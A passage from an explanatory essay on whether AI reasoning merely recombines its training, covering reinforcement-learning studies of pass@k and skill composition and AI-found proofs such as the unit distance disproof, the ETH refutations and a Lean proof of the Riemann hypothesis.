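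The examples must also make clear which subtask each step requires, for every intermediate result the plan might reach. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city". Adding "Australia → Sydney" shows that the subtask is "largest city", since Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital.

Tong and colleagues tested this on an open model with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.2. They gave it extra training in adding six-digit numbers and treated seven-digit addition as the new task. For 3,456,789 + 1,234,567, a plan could be:

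1. Add the first six digits of each number: 345,678 + 123,456 = 469,134.
2. Multiply by 10: 4,691,340.
3. Add the last digits: 9 + 7 = 16.
4. Combine the two results: 4,691,356.

The researchers trained the model on 10,000 examples of each operation their plan required. They also tried a plan whose steps included seven-digit additions, which the model couldn't do reliably. That plan did worse than answering directly, so splitting up a task helps only if the model can do the steps.

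Errors also accumulate. In the analysis by Tong and colleagues, the limit on the total error is the sum of the limits for each step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all 50 steps of a plan right about 61% of the time, and all 500 steps of a longer plan less than 1% of the time. If the model catches and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate over 50 steps rises to 95%.

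Tong and colleagues supplied the plan and did not study how an agent might find one. Any new reasoning seems to have to happen in finding the plan, but it is hard to see how a model could do that by memory alone. Twenty known operations allow about 10 trillion plans of ten steps. Even at only ten tokens per plan, writing them all out would take about 100 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on.

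Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that written steps don't give models this kind of flexibility. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters and a few rules for transforming them, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations of rules the models had seen. The models did very well on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on new ones. The models also did badly when the strings were longer or shorter than in training.

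The models' small size is an obvious objection to this experiment, but the lack of variety in their training may matter more. A network can fit a few rules without learning a general way to combine them, just as the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on a short list of linear rules could fit those rules without learning regression. The experiment shows that a model can write out steps without having a general method, but not how often larger models do so.

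### Learning from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, nobody has to show the model a solution. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each one a score r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

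If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones have −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write attempts like the correct ones.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the scores on that problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning can only make a model do more often what it already does occasionally.

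Researchers test that idea with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might succeed 1% of the time on each of two problems. After training, it might succeed 60% of the time on one and never on the other. Its average pass@1 would rise from 1% to 30%, but its average pass@256 would fall from 92% to 50%.

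### The case that it only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reinforcement learning improved the models' results with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

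Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

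Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models was already available in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker. They calculated that a trained model's solutions were among its base model's more likely outputs, but they checked only two competition problems.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, tested on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 61.4%.

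They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. But accuracy fell to 4.5% when the researchers made the base model write "Wait", another of the trained model's habits, at fixed kinds of places. Pausing to check the work seems to help only in the right places, and reinforcement learning had improved the model's choice of those places, along with many ordinary word choices.

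The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. So the trained model's low score at 256 attempts is partly due to its lack of variety, and the score understates how useful the model's decisions are. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never reach.

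In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) could see more directly which methods a model could choose from. They taught models with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suits one kind of problem. Models taught both methods picked between them at random until reinforcement learning taught them to match the method to the problem, which raised their accuracy above 95% on problems longer than any in their earlier training. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, and none invented the other method.

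These results support the determinism objection less than they first appear to. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the ability came from the earlier training. But pass@k doesn't show whether the model worked out the solution or recalled it.

### The case that it builds new methods

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen abilities the base model already has. ProRL, a 2025 project, continued the training for much longer and reported success on problems that the base model had failed to solve even with many attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model separate functions but withheld their combinations. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply one function to the result of another, including in new settings.

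In both cases the researchers started with a model already trained on a vast amount of text, which might have contained similar combinations. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ruled this out by training a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters. The training data consisted of single replacements. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can shrink to "a" in two replacements, with "bc" as the intermediate step.

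In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to shrink a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. The program checked the format and the final letter, but not whether each replacement followed the rules. For the harder problems, a solution that made one replacement at a time took more than 256 tokens.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each. After 32,768 failures, its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step, and it repeatedly reused them on different problems.

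A model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, but this model's reinforcement learning did not include the two hardest groups. It practised on easier problems, where some attempts succeeded, and the shortcuts it learned there also worked on the harder ones.

The researchers compared this with a simpler method in which the model only imitated its own successful attempts. With the simpler method, the model improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because a successful attempt can contain a bad step and the model imitated the whole attempt. Reinforcement learning also used the failures, so steps more common in failed attempts became less likely.

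The result also depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced valid shortcuts reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of several shrinking steps. When the data contained about as many shrinking steps overall but fewer such runs, the shortcuts never became established.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. After they taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, with up to 16 attempts at each problem. It also replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. Its training had never demonstrated or required this shortcut, and it applied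 it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

In both experiments, the main obstacle was the length limit. The models already had a slow method that might have worked with a higher limit, and reinforcement learning gave them a faster one. Still, neither the small transformer's pretraining data nor the scores it received contained the shortcuts, which means training determined them in the causal sense but not in the content sense. The transformer also did well on problems harder than any it had practised on, so small size alone can't explain the failures that Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues found.

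Combining skills is less reliable in ordinary mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate skills, but they mostly failed on problems that required both. Their accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. Practice on combined problems helps. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of problems with three linked parts after practising on problems with two, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

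The structure of the combination also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They remained weak on structures where most of the operations were in the right-hand part of the expression.

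### Where the dispute stands

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can do. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 58213 into 82135 and then 12135. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but had no practice in combining them. Other versions of the same models also trained on 100 combined examples. The table shows their accuracy on new combinations, before and after identical reinforcement learning:

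| Model | Separate operations only: before | After | With 100 combined examples: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 5% | 31% |

Two of the models never improved without combined examples, even though they could do every step. Gemma did improve. Its training records show that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start improving. Models that had learned only the first operation made no progress unless they first trained on 300 combined examples.

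Qu's explanation fits most of the evidence. If the base model produces complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model has the parts of a solution but rarely combines them correctly, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them, as long as some attempts succeed. If the model lacks a part or never succeeds, it needs help from another source.

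In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 10 problems that a model first solved after little more than 32 attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended up 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions.

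Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. Softmax gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling and enough attempts, any model would write any text, including a proof of any provable theorem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on hundreds or low thousands of attempts. A claim that an ability was already there therefore needs to state the number of attempts, because a solution that appears once in 100 attempts is available in practice and one that appears once in a trillion isn't.

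The experiments also don't show how far this process goes at a larger scale. The largest models tested had about 32 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model, and most of the clearest results come from artificial tasks. In those tasks, reinforcement learning built new methods out of parts the model already had. Repeating this could take a model far beyond the methods it started with, because a method learned in one round can become a part in the next.

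### When the weights change during use

The models discussed so far have fixed weights once training ends, but some experimental systems do not. Behrouz and colleagues, who compared ordinary language models to people with amnesia, designed a system called HOPE in which parts of the network keep changing as the model reads. Some parts change often, so they adapt quickly but retain information only briefly. Others change slowly and retain it for longer. HOPE also includes a component that learns its own update rule.

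The first step of the determinism objection is false for a system like this, because its weights don't stay the same in use. Instead, they follow a rule:

new weights = U(old weights, text)

A critic can repair the objection by pointing out that the developers and the original training supplied both the starting weights and the update procedure, U, which together determine how the system would change in response to any text it might read. Even a component that learns its own update rule does so by a procedure that someone specified in advance. But the repaired version has the same gap as the original, because it concerns only the causal sense of "determined".

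Cotter and Conwell proved that fixed-weight networks can approximate ones that change their weights, so changing the weights may also add less to what a system can work out than one might expect. The practical difference is how long the learning lasts. A system that updates its weights could keep a method it worked out in one conversation and use it on a harder problem months later, if later updates hadn't overwritten it.

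## How new are the mathematical proofs that AI has found?

An open problem has no published solution for a model to recall, so if a model solves one, the solution is new to the world. It may still be a short step from published work, and finding out how short requires tracing each part of the proof to its origin. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) does this for a problem about points in a plane that an internal OpenAI model solved in May 2026. In it, nine mathematicians simplify, check and comment on the proof, so the proof's origins are unusually well documented.

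### Many pairs at one distance

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found that a grid gives many more pairs if the "unit" is a longer distance that occurs in many directions.

On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a step of a across and b up has squared length a² + b². There are 8 steps with squared length 5, such as two across and one up. There are 16 with squared length 65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

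The pattern is easier to see if each grid point is a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Some primes that can't be factored in the ordinary whole numbers can be factored here. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step with squared length 65, and the choice of factor matters: (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, but (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime of this kind offers another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps:

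| Primes multiplied | Squared distance | Distance | Points at that distance from a given point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 33.2 | 32 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 179.0 | 64 |

Shrinking the whole grid then makes the chosen distance one unit. But each doubling requires enlarging the grid by more than the last one did, because the primes get larger and the grid has to grow with the distance. Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows.

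Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. If he were right, the largest possible number of pairs would be below n^1.01 once n is large enough, and the same would hold for any other fixed exponent above 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed exponent above 1.

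### Letting the degree grow

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems taken from number fields. A number field contains the fractions, some roots of polynomials, and everything arithmetic can make from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. Adding i to the fractions gives a field of degree 2, since a + bi is specified by the two fractions a and b. Adding √2 as well gives degree 4.

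In a larger field, each number has several versions, which come from swapping one root of a polynomial for another. For example, swapping √2 for −√2 turns 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) into 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17). In the fields used here, which have degree 2f, each number has f versions, not counting mirror images.

The construction works roughly like this:

1. Fix a radius and collect the numbers in the system whose f versions all lie within that radius.
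2. Plot just one version of each number as a point in the plane. The result is like the shadow of a grid in 2f dimensions.
3. Count the pairs whose difference has size 1. In these fields, a number that has size 1 in one version has size 1 in all of them, so adding it to a point moves every version by only one unit. The new point is therefore often still within the radius.

The numbers of size 1 come from factoring, as they did for Erdős. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 101 splits into one pair of factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. In a suitable field of degree 2f, 101 splits into f pairs, and one factor can be chosen from each pair independently. The number of possible steps therefore grows exponentially with f.

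The number of points also grows exponentially with f. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are n = 100^f points, each with 2^f partners at distance 1. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, each point has about n^0.15 partners, and the exponent no longer falls as n grows.

The actual gain is far smaller. In one explicit example, Alon and colleagues get an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10^-38. The improvement factor, n^(6.24 × 10^-38), doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits, but any fixed increase in the exponent above 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

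### Old parts and a new step

Much of this method had already been published. A prime often splits into "ideals", which multiply like factors but don't correspond to any particular number. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published a way to get numbers from ideals, based on an idea they developed with two colleagues. It sorts the possible products of ideals into classes. If there are more products than classes, some class must contain at least two products, and dividing one by the other gives an actual number. They needed only one such number, for a different purpose, while the new proof requires a great many.

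The construction also needs fields of ever higher degree whose grids don't become too sparse, because otherwise the gain would disappear. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved that infinite towers of such fields exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, and OpenAI's model used a weaker version of their argument.

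Alon and colleagues identify letting the degree of the number field grow without limit as a novel ingredient. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people would have been unlikely to try it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and let the radius grow. This gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses, so one would have no reason to expect from the calculation that a field of higher degree would help. The model instead kept the radius and the primes fixed and changed the field.

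Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields whose degree stayed within a limit. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Someone who has the idea must still choose how large to make the primes and the radius and how much splitting to require, and these choices affect one another.

The model's chain of thought included the idea that very high degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Its proof was also more complicated than necessary, because it made many primes split when one is enough, as Sawin noticed after reading it. A model reciting a finished argument would have been unlikely to take the harder route, but this is weak evidence against recitation, because no finished argument was available to recite.

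### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four things that had to be true of the same good mathematician. The person had to:

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it;
3. think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number fields, and put in the time to do so;
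4. know enough of the relevant number theory to recognise that existing results could finish the proof.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one with similar effort. But she adds that, without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

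The four conditions bear on the determinism objection differently. OpenAI met the first by giving the model the problem. Training met the fourth, since the model could draw on published number theory. The second is harder to attribute to the training text, because most of what mathematicians had written about the conjecture treated it as probably true, and a model that merely reproduced that view would have tried to prove it.

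According to Arul Shankar, most of the model's chain of thought was about building a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Shankar suggests that good intuition, a willingness to try ideas that seemed unlikely to work and a tendency to attempt constructions may all have contributed. Reinforcement learning on other problems might have produced that tendency. If so, the model needed no special insight to start in the right direction. It still had to recognise the right idea among many wrong ones.

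### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

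To make this intuition more precise, Gowers describes a measure that he and his research group in Cambridge have discussed, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is of little use here, because by that measure a proof adds almost nothing to the statement it proves. Gowers instead asks how long a set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The length alone won't do, since an expert could try every possible short hint, so he suggests a measure like

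2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time it takes to finish the proof with their help. Suppose that trying one hint takes one unit of time, and that an expert without hints would need a million units. A good 10-bit hint might reduce this to 500. The total is then 1,024 + 500 = 1,524, so the problem is much easier than it looked. If the only useful hint were 30 bits long, there would be about a billion possibilities to try, and the expert would be better off without hints.

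For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. One bit is enough to encode the choice between "prove it" and "disprove it", but he argues that this hint should count for more because it is surprising. If experts thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false, the usual formula for surprise would value the hint at log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. After that, a general suggestion to extend Erdős's construction would get an expert quite far, since the Gaussian integers are natural to generalise. Sawin proposed a third hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded. Even with that hint, the rest of the proof would probably be more than an exercise.

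Gowers thinks the whole sequence of hints would be fairly short. He suspects that experts would have needed a much longer one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of different distances among n points, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He tentatively concludes that AI may have an advantage on problems whose solutions need few hints, since it has encyclopaedic knowledge and can readily try things that will probably fail. But he also thinks that people find it very difficult to find proofs that need many hints. He would have recommended a paper with this result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it.

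The measure is useful because it treats novelty as a matter of degree, but nobody has calculated it for either proof, and hints are easy to choose once you know the answer. Daniel Litt, who also contributed to the companion paper, told Epoch AI that looking at a finished proof may often be the best way to judge difficulty. He called this "a little dangerous" for evaluating models, because people then decide that whatever a model has proved wasn't very hard. Tsimerman also warns against calling a finished proof obvious.

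### A second system on the same problem

In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) later gave the problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. The system generates many candidate strategies, has other copies of the model look for flaws in them, and combines what holds up. It keeps a record of partial results and failed approaches for later rounds. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution and was meant to prove the same kind of bound.

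If this was an independent discovery, it would count against the idea that OpenAI's model succeeded because of an unpublished note in OpenAI's own training data. But turning off the internet doesn't remove anything from a model's weights. The run is strong evidence only if Gemini's training data ended before the solution became public in May 2026 and the prompt gave no hint of the answer. Choosing this problem was also a kind of help, since the researchers already knew that a solution existed and that a model could find it, so Bloom's first condition was again met in advance.

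Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that people would find hard to explain away, and possible examples appeared not long afterward.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods were known, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method must take exponential time, with an exponent of at least some fixed fraction of n.

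In October 2026, AI refuted the hypothesis twice. According to *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), OpenAI's preprint first appeared on October 17 and Anthropic's, which names Claude as its author, on October 26. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call the refutations perhaps the biggest bombshells in theoretical computer science among the recent AI results. Hundreds or even thousands of published results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis was true.

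The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. An example of such a running time is 2^(n/log n), whose exponent is a shrinking fraction of n but still grows faster than n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results hold in a weaker form if an older hypothesis from 1990 is true, which the refutations do not rule out.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Claude's algorithm works. It counts the satisfying assignments, and this count can be written as an enormous sum of products. The number of steps needed to compute such a sum depends on the order of the work. For example, to add up a(x) × b(y) over ten values of x and ten of y, one can compute 100 products, or one can add the ten a's, add the ten b's and multiply the two totals. A tensor network is a diagram of which factors in the sum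 share variables. When many factors are connected, there may be no single order that takes few steps. The algorithm rewrites a network as a combination of other networks, some added and some subtracted, and computes each in its own order. It then repeatedly applies the same method to the pieces.

Adding and subtracting overlapping counts is an old technique. To count the students who take French or German, one adds the sizes of the two classes and subtracts the number of students who take both. Majdoddin defines a general model of computation based on the algorithm and finds that two existing approaches, rank-one methods and contraction trees, are special cases of it. The new method extends known ones, as with the unit distance problem, and much of the difficulty was in seeing that the extension would be useful.

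Claude couldn't have discovered the algorithm's advantage by running it on examples, because such tests would have shown it to be useless. By Majdoddin's estimate, neither the algorithm nor a family of improved versions can gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, while the visible universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The advantage exists only as a mathematical argument about what happens as the number of variables goes to infinity, so finding it took mathematical work.

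In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they call an elementary refutation. A simple argument against ETH could therefore have been found earlier, but nobody published one for 27 years. Gowers's measure may explain why the simple version came so soon after the others. Mazor and Pass could start out knowing that ETH was false, and that first hint helped a great deal because most specialists had been assuming the opposite.

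The same consideration applies to the two AI preprints, which appeared nine days apart. If Anthropic's researchers had heard about OpenAI's result before Claude found its own, they had reason to have Claude look for a refutation. The two results would then be less independent than they look, even if the algorithms have nothing in common.

### Whose idea was it?

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the solution set off a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed.

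Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution on November 20. That result doesn't settle who contributed what to OpenAI's solution.

Reading OpenAI's proof can't show who had the central idea either, because the proof could be the same whoever had it. An idea can reach a model through its training data, through the prompt, or through researchers who have heard that a certain direction is promising. In the last two cases, the model might still do a lot of difficult reasoning, but it wouldn't have come up with the central method. To trace the idea, an outsider would need dated training records, the prompts, and the instructions the researchers gave, most of which the company holds. For the unit distance problem, mathematicians could at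 least examine the model's chain of thought and see that it tried and abandoned other ideas.

### A proof that nobody has fully read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026. He released a four-page note and, in place of a written proof, 17,374,215 lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

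Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that checking the proof took about a day. Mathematicians rebuilt it on their own computers, confirmed that its final statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, and ran it through several independently written checkers. Five days after the release, a rewritten version needed only 112,827 lines, which suggests that much of the original was padding. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end".

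Lean confirms that each step follows, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from. The little that is known about their origin comes mainly from Alpöge. He set out to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers and mathematicians proved the corresponding hypothesis long ago. Stepanov's method depends on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, as (x − 1)² does at 1. Differentiating a polynomial reveals these repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivative. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this length as the suggestion that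 would most astonish other mathematicians.

By this account, Alpöge chose the analogy and Claude worked out how to use it, going well beyond what he had supplied. The basic strategy therefore clearly comes from earlier work. The long chain may be new, but it is too early to be sure. One of the first guides to the proof is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen statements without proof, according to Fukui.

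Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, concludes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. This judgement is provisional, because Zador is not a mathematician and based the map of the proof on automatic analysis of text and code. It is interesting mainly because the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Making such a connection is a form of recombination, and Tao evidently considered it very hard.

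Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison helps explain why persistence matters, but a chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point. Even ten plausible options at each of 100 steps would give 10^100 routes. A search among that many routes can succeed only if most of the choices made along the way are good.

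Other critics object that the proof explains too little. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. These are serious complaints about the proof's value to mathematicians, but they don't make it less new.

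Novelty may be easier to judge in simpler cases. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already analyzed an AI proof from October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. There may also be a human proof to compare with Claude's. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aims to prove a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists are still examining it. If it is correct, they will be able to see which ideas Masullo needed and which of them Claude avoided by using a different method.

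### Recombination by people

A sceptic would most naturally say of these results that the models recombined what mathematicians had already published. This accurately describes the unit distance result, but whether it counts against the model depends on how people make discoveries.

Hendrik Lenstra used infinite towers of number fields to build error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman later used such towers to pack spheres. Like the model, they applied a tool from number theory to a problem in another field, and other researchers treated the results as original contributions and built on them. The model's step was arguably less obvious in one respect. Codes and sphere packings already involve spaces of many dimensions, so a high-dimensional grid is a natural thing to try, whereas the unit distance problem is set in a flat plane and nothing in its statement suggests using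 higher dimensions.

A sceptic can fairly answer that some human proofs go further than this, such as Guth and Katz's, which Gowers cites, but that is a difference of degree. A standard that requires ideas that don't build on earlier work would also exclude Lenstra's codes, Erdős's own grid (which rests on older results about sums of two squares), and very probably most published mathematics.

Wood points out that a missing citation implies something different for a person than for a model. When human authors don't cite earlier work, their colleagues assume that they didn't know it and had the ideas independently, because professional norms require them to cite their influences. OpenAI's model didn't cite several closely related papers, but it was "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of them. So where its proof resembles published work, we should assume that the training text supplied the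 idea.

A model that has seen a human proof doesn't necessarily follow it, however. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with Euclid's own, looking at which earlier results each proof relied on. Few works of mathematics can be more common in training data. Yet the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled Euclid's, and the pattern held across separate runs and different models. The models were evidently not reciting Euclid's proofs, and they tended to depart from them more often on propositions with more complex proofs. But they might have learned other proofs from later textbooks, so this doesn't show that they invented their own.

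Published successes are also a poor guide to how often models succeed. Wood notes that the unit distance paper doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems. A low success rate would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the next proof, but it matters less to whether a proof is novel. Luck is a poor explanation for pages of correct argument, even if it can explain which of many problems a model solves.

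In the content sense of "determined", training supplied most of the parts of the unit distance proof but, as far as nine experts could tell, not the step that made them work together. The range sense is harder to apply. Published mathematics contains many number fields, counterexamples and Erdős problems, so the task's subject and vocabulary were familiar to a model trained on a large share of it. The only unfamiliar part was the combination that the solution required, and people had been stuck for 80 years because nobody had thought that combination worth trying.
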